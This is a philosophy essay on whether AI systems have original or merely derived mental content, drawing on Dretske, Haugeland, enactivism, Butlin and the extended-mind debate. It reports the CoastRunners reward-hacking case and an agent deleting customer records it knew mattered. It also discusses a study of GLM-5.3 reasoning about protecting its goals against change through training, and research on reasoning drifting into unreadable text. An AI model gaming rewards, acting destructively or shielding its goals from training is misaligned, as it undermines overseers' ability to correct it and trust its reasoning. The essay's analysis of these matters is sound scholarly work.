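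It is unclear how far this sort of training takes a model away from human text. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared several models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with hundreds of attempts, the original models generally solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to use methods they already had. Longer training may take models further from those methods, however, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable models of 2026. The results also concern which problems a model can solve, not what its internal states are about, and a model could start using an old word in a new way without solving any new problems.

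A chess-playing transformer, the type of network that most language models use, offers a hint of what such a change might look like. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. These layers may instead represent familiar concepts in a form that the researchers didn't test for. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, for example, got poor results when they labelled pieces "black" and "white", and better ones when they tried "mine" and "theirs".

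For a language model, the answer probably differs from state to state. Rewards for correct sums don't change whom "Peano" refers to, so a state about Peano still borrows its reference from the people who wrote about him. Suppose, though, that a model has a state that tracks whether two terms in an equation cancel. The model may have acquired this state from textbooks, but training on checked answers then strengthens it because it helps the model get the algebra right. By Dretske's test, the state now has content for the model, just as a pupil who memorised a rule may later rely on it because she has found that it works. A state that first appeared during this training, and that matched nothing in the human-written text, would be a clearer case of original content.

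### People chose the rules and the reward

A critic may say that people gave AlphaZero its content, because they chose the rules and decided what counted as winning. Its content does depend causally on those choices. To see whether it also depends constitutively on people's thoughts, we can imagine that the training stays the same but people's beliefs about it change.

Suppose a trainer teaches a dog to find marijuana but believes she is teaching it to find oregano, because a colleague has mixed up the jars. The dog's state is still about the smell of marijuana. Now suppose a manufacturer builds a gauge from a metal strip that bends with heat. He believes it bends with damp, so he prints "humidity" on the dial. His gauge gives false readings of the humidity, not true readings of the temperature. The manufacturer's intention helps make the dial about humidity, but the trainer's intention doesn't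 make the dog's state about oregano.

AlphaZero is more like the dog. If its engineers had typed in the same rules believing they described an ancient trade negotiation, the network would have learned the same things. Different rules would have led to different content, but only because AlphaZero would have had a different game to learn, just as a jay in a wood without monarchs would have learned about something else.

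A sceptic could add that AlphaZero never deals with actual chess pieces, so its states fit any game with the same structure, as in Haugeland's example of solitaire with dominoes. This would be a serious problem for a state supposed to be about Peano. It matters less for chess, because two people can play chess in the dark by calling out their moves. If they moved dominoes by the same rules, we would probably still call it chess.

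On Dretske's view, what a state represents depends on what learning favoured it for, so the reward helps determine what AlphaZero's states represent as well as causing them. If AlphaZero had received +1 for losing, its states would have had different functions. But a program calculates the reward from the final position, and it would give the same number whatever anyone thought about the game. Ratings from people depend on what the raters believe. A program that checks answers may contain its author's mistakes, but its output doesn't depend on what she believes each time it runs.

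Such mistakes can help show whether content follows the reward or the designers' intentions. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The program learned to steer the boat in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same few targets again and again. If the program's states were about anything, some were about the targets, and the researchers' wishes didn't make those states about the finish line. A vending machine that accepts a slug makes a mistake because its owners want coins, but we wouldn't say that the boat program mistook the targets for the finish line.

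## Does original content require goals of one's own?

The boat-racing program steered towards its targets, but it would have been no worse off if it had missed them all. Some philosophers think a machine like this can't have content of its own, because its states can't be right or wrong *for it* unless something matters to it. Haugeland thought that for anything to matter to a system, it must be committed to getting things right, while others think it must have a living body that has to maintain itself. On a less demanding view, a system has goals if it has learned to do things for the sake of their later results. Many existing machines meet that condition, but it is less clear that anything matters to them.

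### Haugeland on giving a damn

In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), Haugeland retells one of Aesop's fables. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake takes revenge on his animals. Eventually the farmer brings the snake sweets and suggests they call it even. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail.

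Haugeland thinks a reader who had only a list of the facts behind the story, such as that nobody can replace a dead child, would miss the point. We get the point by putting ourselves in the farmer's place, which we can do because we care how our own lives turn out. Computers, he wrote, "don't give a damn", so they can't really understand a story.

Chatbots can now explain the moral of a fable like this, so either a machine can do that without caring or chatbots do care. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends him by rejecting "additive" theories, which treat caring as an optional addition to a system that already understands. It argues that nothing can understand at all without caring and being able to take responsibility. But someone who has never cared about a child still knows what "the farmer's son died" means. The fable is better evidence about what it takes to appreciate a story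 than about what it takes for a state to be about anything.

Haugeland later gave an argument about content itself, which he explains to an interviewer in Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). His main example is science, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state is about something only if it can be right or wrong, depending on what that thing is like.
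2. This is possible only if what a thinker observes can conflict with what she takes to be possible.
3. Such a conflict counts for something only if she is committed to resolving it.
4. She is fully committed only if she would, as a last resort, give up her whole theory.
5. So original intentionality requires a readiness to give up one's whole theory.

The history of astronomy shows what Haugeland means by steps 3 and 4. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers could have ignored the discrepancy, but they looked for a cause and found Neptune. Haugeland calls this ordinary responsibility. Mercury also deviated slightly from its predicted orbit, and astronomers searched for another new planet, but there wasn't one. They eventually had to replace Newton's theory with Einstein's, which took the deeper kind of responsibility.

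The argument requires a readiness to give up beliefs. It has no premise about flesh or death, although Haugeland thought bodily skills were essential to intelligence.

Step 2 is the weakest. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its signal seems to misrepresent what is there, even if the frog could never find out. The philosopher Toribio distinguishes three kinds of failure. A system may malfunction, it may work properly but misrepresent something without being responsible for the mistake ("mindless misrepresentation"), or it may make a "cognitive error", for which it is responsible. Haugeland's argument is plausible as an account of cognitive error, but the frog's mistake looks like mindless misrepresentation, which already seems to involve content.

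Haugeland partly allows for this. He says the deeper responsibility is necessary only for the kind of original intentionality that is, as far as we know, distinctive of humans, and only "at least sometimes and in some people". Most of us have never given up a theory of the planets. If it is enough that some astronomers would give one up, then our thoughts about Mercury depend on theirs, and we would need a reason why a machine's couldn't depend on theirs too.

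Haugeland also used chess to explain commitment to a standard. A player who sees a white pawn on White's own back row knows that something has gone wrong, because pawns don't move backwards, so she will look again or ask whether someone knocked the board. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that he treats the skill of applying such standards as more basic than the skill of recognising pieces, which makes our relation to the world too much like a convention. Giving the standards priority is harmless in chess because people made up the rules, but nobody made up the rules for planets, so observations of them must also be able to overturn our standards.

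He was "quite confident" that computational machines couldn't take responsibility, because a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. But a brain can't refuse to obey the laws of chemistry either, and people still refuse to do things. A chatbot can decline a request while the computer underneath carries out every instruction it receives. So we can't rule out that the chatbot has taken responsibility for something by looking at the computer, though declining a request doesn't prove that it has.

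### A life that can end

Enactivists hold that thinking arises from the activity of a living body. Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is just a molecule, but it is food for the bacterium, because the bacterium will fall apart unless it keeps taking in material and rebuilding itself. Enactivists call this condition precariousness. Downes, who disagrees with Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann, reports that they use embodiment, precariousness and participation with others to argue that language models haven't mastered human language.

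We can set out the general argument in four steps:

1. A state can be right or wrong for a system only if things can go well or badly for that system.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if it has to keep itself in existence by its own activity.
3. Among the things we know of, only living things have to do this.
4. So only living things have states that are right or wrong for them.

Having goals of one's own requires both a body and the risk of ceasing to exist. It doesn't require a readiness to give up beliefs, since bacteria have such goals but presumably have no beliefs.

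Step 2 seems too narrow, because people care about many things that have nothing to do with staying alive. A stamp collector can be wrong about whether a stamp is genuine and care deeply about the mistake, and a mother may risk her life by running into a burning house to save her child. Some enactivists reply that habits and social roles are precarious too, since a collector who never looked at stamps would stop being one. This extension is sensible, but a machine's habits might be precarious in the same way.

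Step 2 also needs more detail, because a candle flame draws in the air that keeps it burning, and we don't think it has a point of view. Many enactivists therefore add that the system must monitor its own condition and adjust before it breaks down. A bacterium does this, but a robot that goes to its charger when its battery runs low also does it in a crude way. An enactivist can answer that a robot with a flat battery still exists and can be recharged, whereas a cat that starves to death can't be revived.

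Even if the argument works, it explains why sugar is good for the bacterium but not why the bacterium represents it as sugar. Hutto and Satne, who belong to this tradition, think such creatures are directed at things without having content. So having a life to lose may be necessary for content but doesn't seem to be enough. A 2023 essay in Epoché Magazine offers more hope for machines, drawing on Haugeland and Heidegger to suggest that designers might eventually make computers give a damn by making them heed limits such as finitude and time.

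### Goals that come from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends a much less demanding account of having a goal. On this account, a system has goals if it has learned to produce some of its outputs because of their consequences. Specifically, its learning must respond to how its actions change the situations it encounters next, and must tend to increase feedback, such as a score, over a whole episode of interaction.

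Butlin's main example is a program that learned to play Atari video games. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction given by this quantity:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose opening a door earns no points but leads to a room where the program's estimate for the best action is 10. If γ is 0.9 and the program's previous estimate for opening the door was 4, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4, or 5. The program therefore raises its estimate for opening the door and becomes more likely to open it next time because of where the door leads.

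An image classifier learns differently. Engineers show it a picture, it produces a label, and they give it the correct label. Its output has no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to output "panda" in order to bring about a later result. It still passes Dretske's test, because it learns to respond to states that indicate pandas. Butlin concludes that the test is too easy to pass to serve as an account of agency.

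Butlin also excludes a robot that engineers programmed to cross one maze, because it does useful things without having learned to. He excludes a network trained to copy the game-playing program move for move, too. The copy opens the same doors, but where they led affected its learning only through the examples it copied. Anyone who thinks that goals depend on what a system can do now will find the second exclusion hard to accept. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. By that definition, a program that plans with a model its engineers supplied could be an agent, but Butlin says that planning without learning isn't enough.

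Butlin's account suggests how a state could be wrong for a machine, though he isn't offering a theory of content. If the game-playing program represents a locked door as open, it will fail by a standard that its own learning established. We can call that the program's mistake without supposing that the program minds making it. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin separately asks what a state needs in order to represent something as good or bad.

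The score may be the program's own goal even though engineers chose it, because people didn't choose their basic goals either. Babies want milk, warmth and company long before they can choose anything. An adult can reject some of these goals, as a hunger striker does, but she refuses food for the sake of something else she cares about, such as justice. If she had to choose a goal for it to be her own, she would have needed an earlier goal of her own to guide that choice, and another before that.

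So a goal can belong to someone who didn't choose it. How the goal works in her now seems to matter more, including whether she can weigh it against other goals and change it, as Dennett's survival robot could. The game-playing program pursues its score but can't weigh that goal against others or change it.

### A chess program, a vacuum cleaner and an agent

We can apply these conditions to three machines: the chess program AlphaZero; a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, avoids the stairs and returns to its charger; and a 2026 agent, built on a language model, that spends a working day looking for a fault in a company's billing software.

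| Condition | AlphaZero | Vacuum cleaner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a body that it must maintain | No | It has a body but doesn't rebuild it | No |
| Risks ceasing to exist | Not by losing at chess | It can break, but it survives a flat battery | People can delete it, but its work doesn't keep it in existence |
| Will give up a belief | It changes its estimates but not the rules | It changes its map | It changes its theories about the fault, and perhaps its view of the task |
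| Has learned from later results | Yes | Only if it learned by trial and error | Yes, if its training included long tasks |

AlphaZero meets Butlin's condition, because the result of each game changed how it evaluated the earlier positions. An older chess computer that searched ahead using values its programmers had written would not meet it. But AlphaZero isn't committed to the rules in Haugeland's sense. If we gave its network an impossible position, such as one with a white pawn on White's back row, it would estimate who was winning as usual instead of treating the position as a mistake.

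Some robot vacuum cleaners won't cross a black rug. They detect stairs by shining light at the floor, and a black rug reflects so little that the sensor registers a drop. In Toribio's terms, this looks like mindless misrepresentation rather than malfunction, since nothing has broken and the robot isn't responsible for the error. If engineers set the threshold for detecting a drop, stopping at the rug may be an error only by their standards. If the robot had instead learned the threshold from its own falls and collisions, the standard would come from its learning. Watching the robot stop at the rug wouldn't reveal how the threshold was set.

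In 2022 Butlin argued that models trained only to predict text were not agents, because their words during training didn't affect what they read next. This reason doesn't apply to many newer models. *GLM-5* (2026), a paper by the developers of the language model of that name, describes methods that let it learn from long and varied interactions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company, Z.ai, used a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces for a later version, which attempts tasks in them. Each command a model types in such a workspace changes what it sees next, and training can reward the model for the outcome of the whole attempt.

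The agent also shows something like ordinary responsibility when it suspects the tax table, runs a test, finds that the table is correct and looks elsewhere. It would come closer to the deeper kind if it concluded that the software was right and the company had misread the law, and said so. But we would still want to know whether it aims at the truth or only at passing a check, since either aim could produce the same behaviour on an easy task.

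*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* draws a distinction that makes part of this testable. A model has "consequence knowledge" if it can explain what an action would lead to, and "consequence salience" if that information affects what it does at the time. Recent incidents give some evidence that models can have the knowledge without the salience. For example, a model might explain why losing customers' records would be a disaster and still run a command that deletes them. This is close to what people mean when they say someone knows better but doesn't care. But an agent whose knowledge reliably guided its actions would still fail the enactive condition, because its existence doesn't depend on anything it does.

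### What GLM-5.3 seemed to protect

A test case came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report noticing, in transcripts of standard tests, that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change future models through training. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

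Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". In their examples, the model appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman are still concerned, because a model with bad goals could reason the same way to keep them.

The goals came from people in the causal sense. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, and the idea that an AI should do what its developers intend is common in human writing. Freire and colleagues would probably call the model an "agentic tool", a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy but whose objectives remain grounded in human design and use.

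The origin of the model's goals doesn't settle whether their content is borrowed, which depends on what exactly the model was trying to protect. Suppose a regular customer orders "the usual". A new waiter who doesn't know what she drinks can still intend to bring it, but what he intends to bring depends on what she meant. GLM-5.3 might have a similar goal, to do whatever its developers want. That goal would depend constitutively on the developers, in that if they had wanted something else, it would have required different behaviour even if nothing inside the model were different.

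The model might instead have a goal such as being honest with users, and also believe that its developers share it. That goal would require the same behaviour whatever the developers thought. Researchers could test which kind of goal the model has by telling it that its developers had changed their minds about some harmless matter, such as whether it should give long answers. If it changed its view of how it should answer, it was probably deferring to them. If it complied but still thought long answers were better, it had some preference that didn't come from deference.

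The waiter's goal can be borrowed in this sense and still be his own, because he wants to bring the drink, plans how to do it and will have failed if he brings the wrong one. Similarly, GLM-5.3's goals could be borrowed if the developers' wishes determine what counts as achieving them, and still be the model's own if they guide its reasoning and action.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought people are distinctive because they care which of their desires move them, like an addict who wishes he didn't want the drug. A model that considers what kind of agent it wants to be is at least producing the words for this kind of concern. Haugeland might not be impressed, since he asked for a readiness to give things up and GLM-5.3 was trying to keep its goals. But he was mainly discussing theories that conflict with the evidence. Someone who avoids his old drinking friends so that he won't start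 drinking again is also protecting a goal, and we would usually take this as a sign of how much it matters to him.

An enactivist could say that GLM-5.3 has no life to protect. Training might change only a set of dispositions, perhaps those of a later model. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes describe their successors as future versions of themselves. But the goal could be the model's own even if that description is wrong, just as a mother's goal that her children be honest is her own even though they are different people.

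It is harder to tell whether the model had these goals. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning developed from elaborate thinking about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. If so, training may have reinforced talk of what the developers want because it helped the model score well, and the goal behind that talk may have been the score. Researchers could remove those passages from the model's reasoning and let it continue. If the model still acted the same way, the passages would be poor evidence of a goal. If its actions changed as the passages would lead us to expect, it would be harder to say that the model was only talking as if it had one.

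## Must a thinking system have content that is not derived?

GLM-5.3 wrote out its reasoning about its goals before it acted. Written words derive their meaning from the people who use the language. In a debate over whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, some philosophers argued that nothing with only derived meaning can be part of anyone's thinking. If they are right, a system with only derived content doesn't think, however well it answers questions.

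### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. To get to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If so, part of his mind is outside his head.

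One objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that nobody describes Inga as believing only that the address was in her memory.

Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person uses as part of her mind. Clark's *Memento's Revenge* lists their conditions. Otto must nearly always have the notebook with him and routinely consult it, he must be able to find things in it easily, and he must trust what he reads there more or less automatically. A book on a shelf at home doesn't qualify.

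Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that a thing doesn't become part of a mind by being connected to one. A pencil doesn't start thinking that two and two are four when a mathematician uses it. They propose that "cognitive states must involve intrinsic, non-derived content", and they count remembering and perceiving as cognition, as well as reasoning. By "intrinsic" they mean that the content doesn't come from convention.

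Adams and Aizawa allow that part of a cognitive state may lack underived content. If the thought that John loves Mary contained something like a full stop, the full stop wouldn't have to represent anything. But they hold that a process involving no underived content at all isn't cognitive. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning only from the conventions of English, so they conclude that the notebook isn't part of his mind. They present this as an empirical claim about people as they are now, and accept that some other creature's mind might extend beyond its head.

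### The imagined circles

Clark replies that people also think with conventional symbols inside their heads. Suppose a woman knows that all the bakers in her choir are sopranos and that none of the sopranos can drive. To work out whether any of the bakers can drive, she imagines a circle for the bakers inside a circle for the sopranos, and a separate circle for the drivers. By convention, one circle inside another means that every member of the inner group belongs to the outer one, yet imagining the circles is clearly part of her thinking.

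Adams and Aizawa answer that convention gives circles on paper their meaning, but a mental image of circles may get its meaning in some other way. Perhaps nobody would have imagined such circles without the convention. But nobody would have imagined a car if cars hadn't been invented, and that doesn't make thoughts about cars conventional. In the terms used here, the image depends on the convention causally, not constitutively. Adams and Aizawa also point out that a community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender because its members can all pick out the flag, whereas people can't pick out a pattern of activity in someone's brain and agree on its meaning.

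This is a good answer to the claim that the image gets its content from society. If everyone else changed the convention, the woman's circles would still stand for bakers and sopranos. But she could have used the same image to plan three flower beds. The image seems to be about bakers partly because of another thought of hers, that this circle will stand for them. If so, the image's content is still derived, but from her own thought rather than from society.

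### Which parts must meet the condition?

Clark accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking requires some underived content. He denies that every part of a thinking system must have it, just as not every part of a conscious system must be conscious. In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, his reply to Adams and Aizawa, he points out that when Otto reads his notebook, his brain has many states with underived content, so the process as a whole meets the condition.

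Clark compares Otto's notebook, which sits in his pocket between readings, with the memory of imaginary Martians who store pictures of printed pages in their heads and read them later. The print gets its meaning from convention, but we would surely count the stored pictures as part of a Martian's memory. Adams and Aizawa could say that the Martian merely has a book in her head, but that is hard to accept if she relies on it as we rely on our memories.

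A blog post, *Correction to* (2010), tightens the condition so that whatever carries content in a cognitive process must carry underived content. This excludes the notebook, but it also excludes the Martian's pictures and perhaps the imagined circles. *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* discusses a more basic challenge from the philosopher Richard Menary. If a note and a thought can have the same content, why should it matter how each got it? One answer is that a note needs a reader, but a person's thoughts can't all need a reader inside her head, or the series of readers would never end. This is a good reason to think that some of a thinker's states must have content without anyone interpreting them, but not that all of them must.

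Clark's point about parts and wholes shows that a notebook could be part of a mind, but it doesn't show that Otto's notebook is part of his. Otto's breakfast also helps him think, and it isn't part of his mind. According to *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, almost everyone can accept that minds could extend into tools, and the controversial claim is that they do so in many ordinary cases. That dispute is partly about what counts as cognition, which neither side claims to have settled.

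### The girl who became a forester

In 1975 Hilary Putnam observed that he could use the word "elm" to talk about elms even though he couldn't tell one from a beech. Similarly, a girl who knows only that elms are trees might hear her grandfather say that the elms are dying and start to worry about them. Her worry is about elms because she defers to people like her grandfather on what the word means. If they had all used "elm" for beeches, she would be worrying about beeches.

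The content of her worry is partly borrowed, but the worry is obviously part of her thinking. So the condition on cognition is plausible only if it allows some of a thought's content to be borrowed.

Twenty years later she is a forester. She can recognise an elm by its leaves, which are lopsided at the base. She checks elms for Dutch elm disease, which beeches don't get, so she wastes her time if she picks the wrong trees. When she makes a mistake, she can find out from the trees, without anybody telling her what the word means. She also no longer defers to her neighbours when they call a beech an elm.

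Suppose she now discovered that everyone else used "elm" for beeches. She might change the word she used, but her beliefs about the disease would still be about the trees she had been checking. The content of those beliefs no longer depends constitutively on other speakers, though it still depends on them causally, since her lecturers taught her most of what she knows. This change was probably gradual. A botanist could still persuade her that a certain tree wasn't an elm, but she would be accepting evidence about the tree rather than deferring to his use of the word.

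A forester needs a way to check her beliefs against elms that doesn't depend on what other people mean by "elm". She doesn't have to recognise elms by sight, because a blind forester could send samples to a laboratory.

A model trained only on text has far more information about elms than the girl did. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, some of its states may already be about elms in their own right. But when its sources conflict, it can only compare them with other sources. Engineers could give it a camera and train it to recognise elms. If people labelled the photographs, it would learn to pick out whatever they called elms, much as the forester learned from her lecturers. If training also rewarded it for predicting which trees would catch the disease, the actual pattern of infection could reveal that some labels were wrong. Researchers could then tell the model that people use "elm"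 for beeches, and see whether it changed only its words or also its predictions.

In mathematics, a model can make this change without a camera. It may have learned the word "prime" from textbooks, but it can divide 91 by 7, get 13 and conclude that 91 isn't prime, even if a textbook lists it as prime. Neither historians nor models can make the change as fully as the forester for a name like "Robespierre", because they know of Robespierre only through people who used his name.

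### Reasoning on the page

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose someone asks how many eggs are left from seven boxes of eight if five eggs have broken. The model might write that seven eights are fifty-six, then that fifty-six minus five is fifty-one. Each time it adds a piece of text, it uses the whole text so far as input for the next piece.

The text a model writes resembles Otto's notebook in some ways. It is always available, and the model uses it at every step and mostly relies on it, though the model sometimes goes back and corrects a step. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The important difference is that Otto still has some memory of his own, while she has only the board. The comparison exaggerates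 a little, because models usually keep the results of earlier calculations too. Levy and colleagues reply that a model could recompute them all from the text.

If the text is like Otto's notebook in having only derived content, Adams and Aizawa would say that it isn't part of any thinking, though the model might still think with its internal states and use the text as a tool. Clark could count the text as part of the model's thinking. But if he is right to grant that thinking needs some content that isn't derived, the model would also need states with such content, because the text couldn't supply it.

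Others compare the text to the words people say to themselves. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens it to thinking out loud, and *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likens reasoning that users don't see to an inner monologue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* leaves open whether inner speech is speech, thought, both or neither. Whichever it is, a woman who silently repeats "left at the church, then second right" understands the words. If a model's text is inner speech in this sense, the model thinks. But we would have to know that the model understood the words before we could call them inner speech.

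We can at least check whether a model's text changes when its internal activity does. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, the researchers could often read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the text revealed it. Stopping the model once it had settled on an answer cut the text by up to 80% on these questions, with similar accuracy, but by only up to 30% on difficult science questions. When a model wrote that it had changed its mind or suddenly seen the answer, its internal activity had nearly always shifted a great deal during the same response. So on an easy question the text may explain an answer the model has already reached, while on a hard one it is more like working the answer out.

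The text may also do a job that has little to do with its meaning in English. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, using the earlier numbers to find each new one. Another program could add ten to each number when writing it down and subtract ten when reading it back. Its notes, 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, would work just as well, but anyone who took "15" to mean fifteen would misread them. Some text may not mean anything at all. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes research that replaced a model's reasoning with filler such as rows of dots, which can help because each extra piece gives the network another round of calculation.

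Training that rewards only the final answer makes private meanings possible. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such training sets no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from human language, while training on a fixed collection of worked examples does. They then trained three small models on school mathematics problems. To measure drift, they had other models guess a trained model's answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question. Two of the models could solve hardly any of the problems before training. After training on rewards alone, their reasoning was harder to follow than that of copies trained on worked solutions. It was also harder for separately trained copies of the same model to follow, which suggests that each copy had drifted in its own direction. The third model could already solve many of the problems,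 and its reasoning hardly drifted.

In one of their examples, a model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which may just be a mistake. The example would be better evidence of a new meaning if the model always used the words in the same odd way and got the right answers by doing so. Sullivan and Koller also cite a finding by Jose that removing unreadable passages from the reasoning of more advanced models makes their answers considerably worse. Those passages must help produce the answers, though the rows of dots show that they could do so without having content.

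If the text is neither a notebook nor inner speech, we can't read it as English to find out whether the model thinks. But some of it might then meet Adams and Aizawa's condition that thought involve underived content. An odd passage that nobody can read may be a better candidate for such content than a clear one, as with the "Tuesday" that rewards led a model to write for seven. Underived content still wouldn't be enough for thinking, because Adams and Aizawa also require the right kind of causal process. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) similarly holds that inference depends on how one state leads to another, not just on what the states are. For example, someone who thinks of pepper whenever she thinks of salt isn't reasoning just because one thought leads to the other.

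Different parts of the same text may need different answers. The "fifty-six" in the egg problem is probably most like an entry in Otto's notebook. Researchers could change it to "sixty-five" and let the model continue. If the model then answered sixty, it would be relying on the written number. If it still answered fifty-one, it probably got the result from somewhere else. But a simple calculating program could also rely on a number it had written down. Anyone who accepts even the weaker form of the condition would therefore still have to ask whether the states that write and read the number have content of their own.
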